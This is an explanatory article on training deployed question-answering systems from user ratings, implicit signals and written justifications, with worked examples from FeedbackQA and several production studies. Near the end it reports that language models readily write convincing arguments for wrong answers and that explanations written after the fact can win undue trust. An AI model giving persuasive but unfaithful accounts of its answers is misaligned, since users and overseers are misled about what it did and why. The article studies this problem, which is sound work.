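# User ratings and written justifications as a training signal for deployed question-answering systems

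## What feedback do users give a question-answering system after release?

A question-answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Search engines, shopping sites and general assistants such as ChatGPT all do this at least some of the time. Before release, developers train the system on questions for which they already have good answers. After release, users give feedback by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, typing a complaint, or rephrasing the question, and developers can train the system on this feedback. It costs little to collect and comes from people who wanted the answer. But it may not be a reliable training signal, because users can rate an answer without being able to check it, and most users never rate anything.

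Take the question "Should I wear gloves when I go out in public to prevent Covid-19?" It comes from FeedbackQA, a dataset of public-health questions that Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, built from the websites of governments and the World Health Organization (WHO). What a user sees in reply depends on the type of system:

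- A retrieval system searches a fixed collection of texts and returns a whole passage. Here it would show a paragraph from the WHO's site, which opens with a no, explains that gloves can lead to self-infection, and moves on to distancing in supermarkets. The model that finds and scores the candidate passages is the retriever.
- An extractive system marks a span of text inside a passage, in this case the few words in which the WHO does not recommend that the public regularly wear gloves.
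- A generative system writes an answer of its own, such as "No. Gloves can carry the virus from a surface to your face."

Readers can often notice when a retrieval system fails, because it usually shows a genuine paragraph about something else. A generative system can instead write a fluent sentence that no source supports, and the screen may show no sign of the error.

### Ratings, written justifications and implicit feedback

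A rating is a judgment of an answer, chosen from a fixed set of options. For the gloves question, it could be a thumbs up or one of the four labels that Li and colleagues offered: "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad".

A written justification is free text in which someone explains what is good or bad about the answer, or what it lacks. One rater wrote that the gloves passage answered the question directly and told people not to wear gloves in public. Another question in the same dataset asked whether students could work in aged care, and the system returned a passage on precautions for care homes. The rater explained that the passage covered guidelines for staff but not students, a reason that a thumbs down would not have recorded. When Li and colleagues sorted 100 justifications by content, they found general verdicts in nearly all of them, along with summaries of what was useful,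 irrelevant or missing. Justifications for "excellent" answers mostly named the useful part, and those for "bad" answers mostly named what was wrong or absent.

Developers infer implicit feedback from a user's behaviour or next message, without asking for a rating. Someone who gets the gloves paragraph and immediately types "do I need gloves in a supermarket" has probably not found what they wanted. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant. Users repeated a question 10,337 times, rephrased one 4,773 times, complained 199 times and dismissed the answer 187 times. The researchers also counted 756 skims, in which the user sent the next message within 30 seconds and too soon to have properly read an answer of that length. Users clicked the dislike button 65 times in the same sessions.

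The larger number includes ambiguous reactions. Hong and colleagues give the example of a user who shares an answer, which they might do because it is good or to complain about it. The researchers identified repeated and rephrased questions by their word overlap with the previous question, then had a language model check the matches. A developer also has to decide which reactions to count. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns as it works, the scoring instructions assign a reaction 100 points if it shows that the result was exactly right, 80 if acceptable, 20 if it needs adjusting and 0 if wrong. They leave sarcasm, silence, hedging and thanks for the effort unscored because none is a clear verdict on the result.

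The tone of users' messages is another source of feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to grade the sentiment of messages that 372 Google developers sent to an internal coding assistant. They treated each follow-up message as a comment on the previous answer. About 8% of all messages carried sentiment, mostly negative. When two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, the model's labels agreed with theirs in roughly three cases out of four. That is good enough for finding conversations worth reading, but the labels would be wrong fairly often if used for training.

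### One answer at a time

Somebody who asks the gloves question normally sees one answer. If they click thumbs down, the developer learns only that this passage disappointed them, and nothing about the passages the retriever ranked below it. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

Before release, developers usually gather judgments by hiring annotators, giving them instructions, and showing them two or more answers to the same question. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), a study of longer answers to ambiguous factual questions, paid workers compared answers in pairs and spent about six minutes on each question. Two workers judged each of 300 examples so that the researchers could measure agreement. A user's click takes about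 a second. The user has no instructions and no other answer to compare, and usually nobody else rates the same answer. However, users know what they meant by their questions, which annotators have to guess.

Developers usually feed clicks into an intermediate model rather than directly into the answering system. A reranker rescores the few candidates that the retriever found and can change which one ranks first. A reward model predicts how a person would rate an answer, and the developer then trains the answering system to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A judge model is a language model instructed to score an answer or choose between two.

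Language models used as judges are not yet a good replacement for users' own verdicts. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 answers, half of which had pleased users and half of which had not. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good answers but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 were biased towards approval. A reward model that the researchers trained on real feedback identified 72.4% of the bad answers, but it also rejected more of the good ones.

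### How products ask for feedback

The form a product uses to ask for a rating affects the feedback it gets. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied these forms with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, found that 8 had no feedback form, and catalogued the other 32, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search and Amazon's shopping assistant. Next, 24 eBay specialists (designers, engineers, lawyers and others) each assessed three products against 11 criteria. The researchers then built a prototype form and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try to use it to report an imagined problem. The study came out in October 2026, but the inspection dates from about March 2025, so some of the forms will have changed. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four authors, and supplied both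 the specialists and the users. The study is useful for its list of faults, but the researchers did not estimate how common each one is.

Some of the faults reduce the amount of feedback. Several products hid the feedback button in a menu, or showed it only when the user hovered over or long-pressed the answer. Some forms required details, which can drive away a user who would have left only a vote. Many did not confirm that the feedback had arrived, and most did not explain who would see it or what the company would do with it.

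Faults that make the votes' meaning unclear are worse for anyone who plans to train on them. The 13 users disagreed about whether the thumbs under an answer referred to the text just produced or to the whole feature, so a vote against the feature may be recorded as a label on an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Some users who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, thought the thumbs were a poll and looked for a way to file a report instead, so a count of thumbs down would miss them. The products also prompted users for negative feedback almost everywhere, but for positive feedback much less often, or in less detail.

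The wording of feedback options matters for the same reason. Frik and colleagues warn that buttons marked "Like" or "Helpful" can steer users towards judging an answer's appearance or its value to them personally, and away from faults such as bias. Someone who has just bought a box of gloves may well dislike the WHO's paragraph, and someone who wanted to know about masks may find it unhelpful. Neither click shows whether the paragraph is correct, so a developer who treats the clicks as accuracy ratings has mislabelled the data. The researchers offer this warning as design advice, without an experiment comparing labels, but their interviews include smaller examples of wording affecting feedback. Given the option "Unsafe", users thought mainly of physical danger and hardly of online harassment. When the text box asked for "any other feedback", some assumed that it was only for problems missing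 from the list above it, and so would not have used it to explain the problem they had ticked.

They recommend a simple form with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the words "Share feedback" directly below the answer, six to eight preset reasons, and a large text box. The reasons and text box are optional.

### How few answers users rate

Most answers go unrated, even when the rating button is visible. One of the clearer records comes from a related kind of system, OpenAIReview, a public web tool that takes a research paper and returns critical comments, each attached to a passage. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) followed the tool for thirteen weeks, during which it reviewed about 1,100 papers. Users could vote each comment up or down.

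| Deployment | What users saw | Explicit ratings | Share rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI assistant (Hong and colleagues) | 40,000 sessions | 65 dislikes (likes not included) | 0.16% |
| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | about 36,000 turns | about 200 thumbs up or down | 0.6% |
| OpenAIReview (Nguyen and colleagues) | 27,587 comments | 407 up, 283 down | 2.5% |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because a session can contain many answers. The percentages for OpenAIReview are also easy to misread, because the 1.5% up-votes and 1.0% down-votes that Nguyen and colleagues report are shares of all the comments shown. Of the 690 votes, 59% were up and 41% were down. The remaining 97.5% of comments received no vote, and their readers may have been satisfied, been indifferent or never got that far.

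Users who rate answers tend to approve of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of user ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude were thumbs up in two monthly samples from late 2024. Among the Google developers' messages, there were about seven negative ones for each positive one. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because users have to say what was wrong with an answer to get a better one, but can get on with their work without writing a thank-you. The products and their users differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a developer who switched from counting thumbs to reading messages might wrongly conclude that the system had got worse. People who vote are also self-selected, so their ratings may not reflect what other users think.

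For each of the 283 down-votes on OpenAIReview, Nguyen and colleagues had a judge model compare the comment with the paper and assign a likely reason for the vote. It classed 71% of the comments as unhelpful: 109 flagged a problem that did not exist, 49 were trivial and 43 asked for detail that the paper could reasonably leave out. Another 18 were about garbled characters from the file conversion. In 63 cases (22%), the judge model rated the comment correct and substantial even though the author had voted it down.

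These reasons are guesses, since nobody asked the voters. The researchers checked 26 of them by hand and agreed with 23. All three disagreements were about whether a point was trivial or substantial, so the researchers treat the 22% as an upper limit. A single paper accounted for 41 of the down-votes because one user objected to a great deal. Without that paper, false alarms were still the largest group, at about a third. Down-votes here were usually fair complaints, but a system that learned to avoid them would also learn to withhold some correct criticism.

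The tool also had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so some users apparently clicked it to dismiss comments they disliked. If the developers had counted every click as approval, they would have labeled some disliked comments as approved.

### Paid workers in place of users

Many studies of user feedback collect it from paid crowdworkers instead of real users, because real logs are private and contain few ratings. Li and colleagues, who call their setup "a simulation of a deployed model", collected 9,434 pieces of feedback this way through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers who had passed a test of their rating accuracy and paid them $0.40 for each rating with its justification. People other than the workers had written the questions beforehand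 to fit particular passages. Each worker saw the system's top two passages for a question and rated both, and three workers judged every pair of question and answer.

More recently, language models have begun to take over the role of the user. In *Learning through Discernment*, a program samples a persona and a type of behaviour, such as asking for a change or giving up, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes the simulated shopper's next message to match.

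Both substitutes remove the difficulties particular to user feedback. Every answer gets a reaction, and the reactions come from crowdworkers who have passed a test, are paid to do the job properly, and have no stake in the answer. Li and colleagues warn that feedback in real systems could be noisy and open to deliberate attack, but neither problem arises with these workers. Results from such data can show that a method works when feedback is plentiful and honest.

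## How are ratings used to choose a better answer?

A retriever often finds the right passage but fails to rank it first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* with a customer-service assistant that answers from a list of frequently asked questions. The right entry was among the top 50 candidates for 97% of 309 messages, but the reranker they started with put it first for only 56%. A model that learns from user feedback which passages people find useful could close some of that gap by reordering the candidates, without changes to the retriever.

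Web search engines have long used clicks to improve their rankings. *NExT-Search* (2025) describes a cycle in which the engine treats clicks and skips as judgments on documents and adjusts its ranking, and the better ranking attracts more users, who click more. Li and colleagues tried using explicit ratings in 2022 with FeedbackQA, which they present as the first dataset of user feedback for a question-answering system that retrieves passages. Their models are now old, but the method is simple enough to work through by hand, and their control shows how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

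### The FeedbackQA data

The 2,951 passages come from the Covid-19 pages of the WHO and of the governments of Australia, Canada (in practice Quebec), the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the 27,722 questions came from the sites' own frequently asked questions, and crowdworkers wrote the others to fit a given passage, so every question has a known correct passage. Li and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing between versions of a model (the validation set) and 20% for the final test.

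The researchers trained a separate retriever for each of the five sources, and three crowdworkers judged each of the top two passages it retrieved for a question. Of the 9,434 feedback items, 3,668 were for the UK, 2,628 for the US, 2,264 for Australia and 874 for the WHO. The researchers collected none for Canada, to find out whether feedback on the other four sources would help with a fifth.

The workers saw only the retriever's two top-ranked passages, so many of the "bad" labels are for near misses, such as the care-home passage for the question about students in aged care. A reranker has to learn to identify these mistakes.

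### From ratings to a new ranking

The retriever converts the question Q and each passage A into vectors and multiplies them to get a similarity score, S(Q, A). A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(A is correct) = exp S(Q, A) / (sum of exp S(Q, A′) over all passages A′)

Suppose the aged-care question has only three candidate passages, with invented scores of 3.00, 2.78 and 1.39. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 16.1 and 4.0, which sum to 40.2, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Training raises the probability of the known correct passage. To save time, the sum of exponentials during training includes only the question's own correct passage and the correct passages for the other questions in the same batch.

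The reranker takes the question and one passage together as input and predicts the probability of each of the four labels, from "bad" to "excellent". Its training target is the share of workers who chose each label. If three workers rated a passage "excellent", "excellent" and "bad", the target is 2/3 for "excellent", 1/3 for "bad" and 0 for the other two labels.

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the target:

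D = sum over the labels y of target(y) × ln [target(y) / predicted(y)]

Labels with a target of 0 add nothing to the divergence. A prediction of 0.50 for "excellent", 0.30 for "bad" and 0.10 for each of the others gives a divergence of 0.23. A more confident prediction of 0.90 for "excellent" and 0.04 for "bad" gives 0.51, so training pushes the model away from it. If the researchers had taken a majority vote, the target would have been 1 for "excellent", and the confident prediction would have had the lower divergence (0.11 against 0.69).

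When the system receives a new question, the reranker scores only the retriever's top five passages. The final score is a plain sum:

score(A) = P(A is correct), from the retriever + P("excellent"), from the reranker

Suppose passage A, on precautions in care homes, has a retriever probability of 0.50 and a predicted 0.20 chance of being rated "excellent". Passage B, on students' working hours, has a retriever probability of 0.40 and a predicted 0.55 chance of an "excellent" rating. Adding the two numbers gives A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.95, so B moves to first place.

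Because the reranker adds its prediction to the retriever's score, in practice the ratings mainly change which answer wins when the retriever's scores are close. If the retriever gives A 0.95 and B 0.05, B can win only if its predicted chance of "excellent" is more than 0.90 higher than A's. The ratings also can't move a correct passage out of sixth place.

Li and colleagues also tried scoring passages by their expected rating, from 0 for "bad" to 3 for "excellent", but this worked less well. One possible reason is that an expected rating favours passages that are reliably good over ones that might be excellent. A passage that is certain to be "good" has an expected rating of 2, while one that is equally likely to be "excellent" or "bad" has 1.5, even though the second is the better choice if only one passage is correct.

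### Training on raters' disagreement

Using the share of workers who gave each rating as the training target keeps the information that one of the three disagreed. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) says that most training methods assume disagreement between raters is error, while others treat it as meaningful. For instance, raters may disagree because a question has two readings and the passage answers only one. The paper also cites research in which models that learned the full distribution of labels, and then gave the most likely one, often did better than models trained on single labels.

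More recent evidence supports this. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on the full spread matched human raters' distribution more closely than models trained on majority votes, and could train for longer without overfitting. The paper's argument for the form of KL divergence used above is less sound. It claims that the reverse form, with prediction and target swapped, would lead a model whose target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to put all its probability on the first label. But both forms are zero when the prediction matches the target and positive otherwise, so they have the same optimum and favour different predictions only when the model cannot match the target exactly. A more practical objection to the reverse form is that, with three raters, most targets contain zeros, and the reverse divergence becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that nobody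 chose.

Three ratings are also a very rough estimate of what users in general think. If two thirds of all users would call a passage "excellent", three randomly chosen raters will split two to one in its favour only 44% of the time, and all three will say "excellent" 30% of the time. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found slight improvements from training on the spread of three to five raters' labels, mainly in how well the model's confidence matched reality. It warns, however, that so few raters may not show how the crowd is divided. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) tries to get more information from a small group by also using each rater's stated confidence.

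Developers of live systems rarely have even three ratings of the same answer. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) reports on a question-answering system for advertising in which users liked 0.21% of answers and disliked 0.26% before an upgrade. At that rate, the system would have to give the same answer about 640 times to collect three ratings. Single ratings can still teach a model about disagreement if similar questions come up often enough, because training on many individual ratings has, on average, the same target as training on the proportion of raters who gave each rating. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) therefore compares the two approaches on the same distribution of raters' labels, changing only whether the model receives the whole distribution or one label at a time.

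### How much accuracy improved

Li and colleagues measured precision at 1, the percentage of questions for which the correct passage came first. They tested the original retriever, built on the language model BERT, and a stronger one built on BART, for which they had collected no feedback. The table gives the averages for all five sources and the results for Canada and the WHO.

| Method | BERT: all | BERT: Canada | BERT: WHO | BART: all | BART: Canada | BART: WHO |
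|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 64.75 | 81.49 | 81.19 | 67.42 | 82.49 | 81.97 |
| With reranker trained on feedback | 66.59 | 83.74 | 77.05 | 69.12 | 84.38 | 82.51 |
| With reranker trained on pre-release data | 65.98 | 83.20 | 77.96 | 68.33 | 82.76 | 82.33 |
| With reranker trained on both | 67.97 | 84.99 | 78.51 | 70.10 | 85.35 | 83.61 |

The feedback reranker improved on the BERT retriever by 1.84 points, but the ratings do not account for all of that gain. A reranker is a second model that adds parameters and reads the question and passage together, so it might improve accuracy whatever its training data. The researchers therefore trained a reranker of the same design on the pre-release questions, labelling the correct passage "excellent" and randomly drawn passages "bad". This control, which used no ratings, improved accuracy by 1.23 points. The feedback reranker had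 far less training data but was more accurate than the control by 0.61 points with BERT and 0.79 points with BART, though only the BART difference was statistically significant.

A developer with a working system already has the pre-release data, so the more useful comparison is between that data alone and that data plus feedback. Adding the ratings improved results by 1.99 points with BERT and 1.77 with BART, both significant gains. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other, perhaps because randomly drawn passages are easy to reject while the rated ones include near misses. Li and colleagues also tried labelling the retriever's own top predictions as "bad", which should have supplied near misses without human ratings, but this worked slightly worse than random passages. Some of those predictions may have answered the question well even though it was written for another passage,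 and they were labelled "bad" automatically, without a human rater who would have noticed.

The improvement on Canadian questions suggests that the reranker learned something about what makes a passage a good answer, beyond the content of the rated pages. With the BART retriever, it raised accuracy on these questions by 1.89 points, compared with 0.27 for the control, even though the feedback includes no Canadian questions and the pre-release data include 8,844. However, the transfer was between similar sources, since all five are official English-language pages about the same disease.

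With the BERT retriever, accuracy on WHO questions fell from 81.19 to 77.05, a drop of roughly six questions out of about 138 in the test set. The overall figures are plain averages of the five sources, so these 138 questions count as much as about 2,700 American ones. The other two rerankers also lost accuracy on WHO questions, so bad feedback is unlikely to be the cause.

The baseline score for the BERT retriever may be wrong. Its results without a reranker are identical to the second decimal, for every source, in the test table and the appendix's validation table. Two different sets of questions are unlikely to produce the same six numbers, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error. If the error is in the test table, readers can't tell from the published figures how much the rerankers helped the BERT retriever, or whether they harmed it on WHO questions. The problem doesn't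 affect comparisons between rerankers or the BART results, which do differ between the two tables. With BART, the feedback reranker gained 1.70 points overall and 0.54 on WHO questions.

Even at face value, the improvement is modest. The BART retriever without feedback (67.42) was more accurate than the BERT retriever with feedback (66.59), so replacing the retriever raised accuracy more than collecting thousands of ratings. The ratings remained useful after the replacement, which matters to a company that changes its models every few months.

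Li and colleagues' data collection also makes the task easier than it would be in a released product. The raters were paid and screened, and the questions were written to fit passages in the collection, so there was always a correct passage to find. Real users ask about things the collection does not cover, and a reranker that only sorts candidates will still put a passage first. But the test may understate the benefit, because it counts only one passage per question as correct. If the reranker promotes a different passage that answers the question equally well, that counts as an error in precision at 1.

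### What reranking adds in current systems

BERT and BART are small by today's standards, and most current question-answering systems have another step after ranking. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model generates an answer from the top passages. If the first passage is poor, the model can use a lower-ranked one, so a better ranking might matter less than it did in 2022.

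*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that reranking Google search results improved a language model's research on open-ended questions. The average score was 54.0 without reranking and between 56.1 and 60.1 with it, depending on the reranker. Rerankers trained on questions with short, fixed answers did well on that kind of question but generalised poorly to open-ended research.

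*EncouRAGe* (2025) reports weaker results for reranking. It tested two ready-made rerankers on samples of 2,000 questions from four datasets, and neither notably improved results on questions about tables. On financial reports that mix text and tables, one produced seemingly random rankings, which the paper attributes to a lack of such material in the reranker's training data. The paper recommends using a reranker only if it has been trained on the dataset in question. The success on Canadian pages fits this pattern, because their format and subject matched those of the rated pages. User feedback has an advantage as training data because it comes from the questions and documents that the system actually handles.

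### Rerankers trained on feedback in live systems

Engineers at Microsoft use an internal assistant called Copilot DECO to answer technical questions. In *FLAIR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added user ratings to the assistant's ranking without training a new model, because the documents change too often for regular retraining. The assistant cites the documents it used, so the researchers can link a rating of the answer to those documents. The system stores each cited document with the question and a value from −1 to +1.

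When a new question comes in, the system looks up the stored ratings of each candidate document and keeps those from sufficiently similar questions. It multiplies each rating by the similarity between the two questions and averages the results to get the document's vote. Suppose a document has a +1 from a question with a similarity of 0.90 and a −1 from one with a similarity of 0.80. Its vote is (0.90 − 0.80) / 2 = 0.05. With a similarity threshold of 0.85, only the first rating would count, and the vote would be 0.90. The system discards documents with negative votes, sorts the rest by vote, and breaks ties by ordinary relevance. One favourable rating can therefore lift a document above every unrated one, whereas FeedbackQA only adds a predicted rating to the retriever's score.

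Users had rated 2.4% of queries in one deployment and 4.4% in another, so Zhang and colleagues ran their main test as a simulation. A language model wrote questions from the documents, and an automatic rule gave five stars if the system retrieved the right document and one star if it did not. Across 6,000 queries, two thirds of them repeats, feedback raised the share of repeated questions with the right document in the top ten from 57% to 75%. For new questions, the share stayed at 58%. Attaching sample questions written by a language model to each document raised the share for new questions to 70% without user feedback.

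Stored votes of this kind act as a memory of past questions. They are most valuable where many people ask the same thing, as the employees of one company probably do. The researchers also replayed real questions that users had rated highly, and the system almost always found the same documents as before, which they call unsurprising. When they replayed low-rated questions, the system returned almost entirely different documents, but nobody had established which documents would have been right.

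In *DMA*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect from a method that does train new models. Votes on individual passages train one scorer. Reactions to a whole turn, such as copying the answer, asking for a new one or clicking a thumb, train a second scorer that ranks lists of passages. Comparisons between two answers train a reward model, which predicts a reward for each list of passages. The more one list's reward exceeds another's, the higher the predicted probability that people will prefer its answer. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. The same language model writes both answers with the same instructions and random seed, so that any preference reflects the passages. The researchers then train the list scorer to produce lists with high predicted rewards, and compress the results into a small model that ranks a list in under ten milliseconds.

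In a randomised trial lasting several months, the share of sessions that satisfied users rose from 62.11% to 77.37%. This is strong evidence that feedback can make users more satisfied with a live product. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the researchers trained the system on users' approval and then measured approval. However, they also report improvements on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two public sets of questions with known answers.

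Wu and colleagues had people, assisted by AI, review logged customer-service conversations before using them as training data. The reviewers worked out whether each failure came from retrieval, ranking, the final choice of answer or something else, so that they did not attribute every bad answer to the reranker. A reranker trained on the reviewed logs put the right entry first for 28 of 37 held-out queries, up from 21. In a separate test of 200 sessions, it put the right entry first 79.2% of the time, up from 69.4%, but the number of sessions with correct answers rose only from 173 to 177. The language model that makes the final choice sees several candidates, so it was presumably already correcting many of the ranking errors.

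### When a model supplies the feedback

In a RAG system, a user who clicks thumbs down is rejecting an answer written from several documents, most of which they have never opened. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, describe this as a serious problem for Baidu's AI search. Baidu used to train its ranking on clicks on individual pages, but those clicks are now incomplete or missing, and feedback on whole answers is rare, late and hard to trace to a document.

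In the method Zhong and colleagues call "answer-level feedback learning", the feedback comes from language models instead of users. The system breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each against further search results. If the answer passes, the system grades every source document from 0 to 4 for its contribution to the answer. It repeats the grading with the documents in different orders, because the order can affect the result. When the researchers trained the ranking on these grades instead of clicks, the share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation rose by 4.2 percentage points. Human annotators, who did not know which system had produced which answer, preferred the new system's answers more often than the old one's, by a margin of 4.8% of comparisons. The human result deserves more weight, since the automatic evaluation relies on a language model with criteria much like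 those used in training.

The word "feedback" is often used this loosely. *Less is More* (2025) trains a reranker on "real downstream generator feedback", which records whether a language model answers correctly when given a particular sentence. *DynamicRAG* (2025) also trains its reranker on a language model's output. This kind of feedback is plentiful and easy to collect, but the test in *Less is More* requires questions with known answers, so a developer who uses it is again relying on pre-release data.

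Other researchers simulate the users. *Embedding Surgery* (2026) corrects rankings using either a language model's verdicts or simulated clicks. Its "noisy" user has a 0.2 probability of clicking on an irrelevant document. Its "near-random" user has a 0.4 probability of clicking on an irrelevant document and a 0.6 probability of clicking on a highly relevant one. Apart from a bias towards results in certain positions, the simulated users' mistakes are random, and with enough clicks even the near-random user reveals which documents are better. If real users all preferred the same wrong answer, collecting more of their clicks would not reveal the better one.

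Real users still help test these systems. The Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu tested a new reranker, described in *R3A* (2025), on 10% of its traffic for a week. The new answers were better than the old in 23% of comparisons, worse in 6% and about the same in the rest, and the rate at which users searched a second time fell by 1.03%. In a similar two-week trial of the advertising system in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, the dislike rate fell from 0.26% to 0.14%. Ratings that rare would provide little data for training on individual answers, but a busy service can collect enough of them in two weeks to compare two versions of the whole system.

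## How can written justifications teach a system to explain its answers?

Even after reranking, a system sometimes puts the wrong passage first, and the user has to notice the mistake. A short note beside the answer could help, for instance by pointing out that the passage on care homes covers staff but not students. FeedbackQA's raters had already written thousands of such notes, so Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate them and tested whether its explanations helped people judge answers.

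### What raters write

The raters' comments include examples of all four parts that Li and colleagues found in justifications:

- Review (a general verdict or a comment on quality): one rater wrote that an answer "could improve grammatically".
- Useful content: a rater noted that one passage explained how people, including adolescents, could protect themselves online during the pandemic.
- Irrelevant content: after a question about a pandemic visa, a rater noted that the passage was about visas for work in critical sectors.
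- Missing content: the same rater added that the passage had nothing on applying for the pandemic visa.

The visa comment also opened with a review ("This does not answer the question"), so it contained three of the four parts. Readers can check the remarks about content against the passage but must take the review on trust.

### Explaining first, then rating

The explanation model is a variant of the reranker that uses BART. BART's encoder reads the question and the passage, and its decoder generates an explanation word by word. A small extra layer then predicts the rating from the decoder's final internal state. In one example, the question was about restrictions on travellers landing in the US, and the system had retrieved a passage on how pilots report illness on board. The model generated an explanation that the passage was irrelevant because it explained what to do about a sick passenger.

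Having the model write out its reasons before the rating made the rating slightly less useful for ranking. On the validation set with the BART retriever, the explaining model put the correct passage first for 69.86% of questions, compared with 70.70% for a model that predicted only the rating. With the BERT retriever, the figures were 68.68% and 68.91%. Li and colleagues suspect that they had too little feedback for the harder task, and they used the rating-only model for their main reranking results. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues had also found that models struggle to learn from human explanations.

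With the BART retriever, the explaining and rating-only models differed most on the Canadian questions, for which there was no feedback. The explaining model lowered accuracy on these questions from 85.75% to 84.20%, while the rating-only model raised it to 86.84%. Learning to write about the rated pages may have made the explaining model less reliable on other pages, although with the BERT retriever the two models differed by less than half a percentage point on the Canadian questions.

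### The human test

Li and colleagues took 60 answers from feedback they had held back from training and asked crowdworkers to label each one "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". The middle label combined the original ratings "good" and "could be improved". Each worker took part in only one of four conditions, and two workers judged each answer in each condition. In one condition, workers saw only the question and the answer. In the other three, they also saw either a summary of the passage by a standard summarisation model, an explanation by the model trained on feedback, or a justification by a human rater. The researchers included summaries because many of the human justifications summarise the passage.

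Accuracy was the share of labels that matched the original rating in FeedbackQA. The researchers measured agreement between the two workers with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the answers in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| What workers saw with the answer | Matching labels out of 120 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83 | 69.17% | 0.31 |
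| Summary of the passage | 89 | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Generated explanation | 98 | 81.67% | 0.71 |
| Human justification | 106 | 88.33% | 0.80 |

Workers gave 15 more matching labels with generated explanations than with no explanation, probably not by chance. They gave only nine more than with summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that any explanation may help by making workers think harder about the answer. That could explain the small gain from summaries, but not why agreement jumped with generated explanations, since summaries left agreement unchanged.

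### What the accuracy figure measured

Workers could have matched the original ratings without checking anything, by copying the verdict in the explanation. The generated explanation for the gloves passage begins "This answer is excellent", and the one for the travel passage begins "This answer is irrelevant to the question". Copying would work whenever the model had predicted the rating correctly. It would work even better with the human justifications, because each one presumably came from the person whose rating counted as the right answer.

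Copying could also explain the high agreement. Two workers who repeat the same verdict will agree even if it is wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading explanation can raise agreement. If users of a released product read "This answer is excellent" before they rate an answer, their ratings will partly repeat the model's verdict, and a developer who trains on them will reinforce the model's mistakes.

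Hase and colleagues call this problem leakage. To detect it, they give a second model the explanation without the question and see whether it can guess the label. By this test, human explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time in a set of sentence pairs. They then calculate how much the explanations help, separately for those that leak and those that do not, and average the two results:

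adjusted gain = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

Each gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 raise it from 60% to 65%. The overall gain is 29 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20 points.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, since most explanations include their conclusion. They also measured how well an observer could predict a model's output, whether or not the output was right. But the FeedbackQA test needed some control for leakage. A fifth group of workers who saw the model's verdict without its reasons would have been a simple one. If that group had also scored about 82%, the reasons would have added nothing. Li and colleagues also give only overall figures, which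 don't show how workers responded when the generated explanation was wrong.

### Usefulness, persuasiveness and faithfulness

An explanation is useful if it helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, persuasive if it makes them more likely to accept the answer whether or not it is correct, and faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its output.

The FeedbackQA explanations may be useful, but they do not faithfully describe why the system chose a passage. The retriever picked its candidates by comparing vectors, and the explanation model had no access to that comparison. The ratings that changed the order came from the rating-only model, which writes no explanations. Users would therefore read a separate model's comment on the result, written in the style of a crowdworker. A user could learn from it whether a passage covers gloves, but a developer could not learn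 why the system retrieved the care-home passage.

Current language models can produce an argument for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to 12 factual questions, so they asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting detail either way.

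Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 and asked whether the accompanying explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When a different model had written the explanation afterwards, 83% of responses were favourable, compared with 56.5% when participants saw the reasoning text that R1 had generated before its answer. R1's text may not reflect how it reached the answer, but the other model was justifying an answer it had not produced.

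### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who answered hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants also rated the quality of the justification from 1 to 7.

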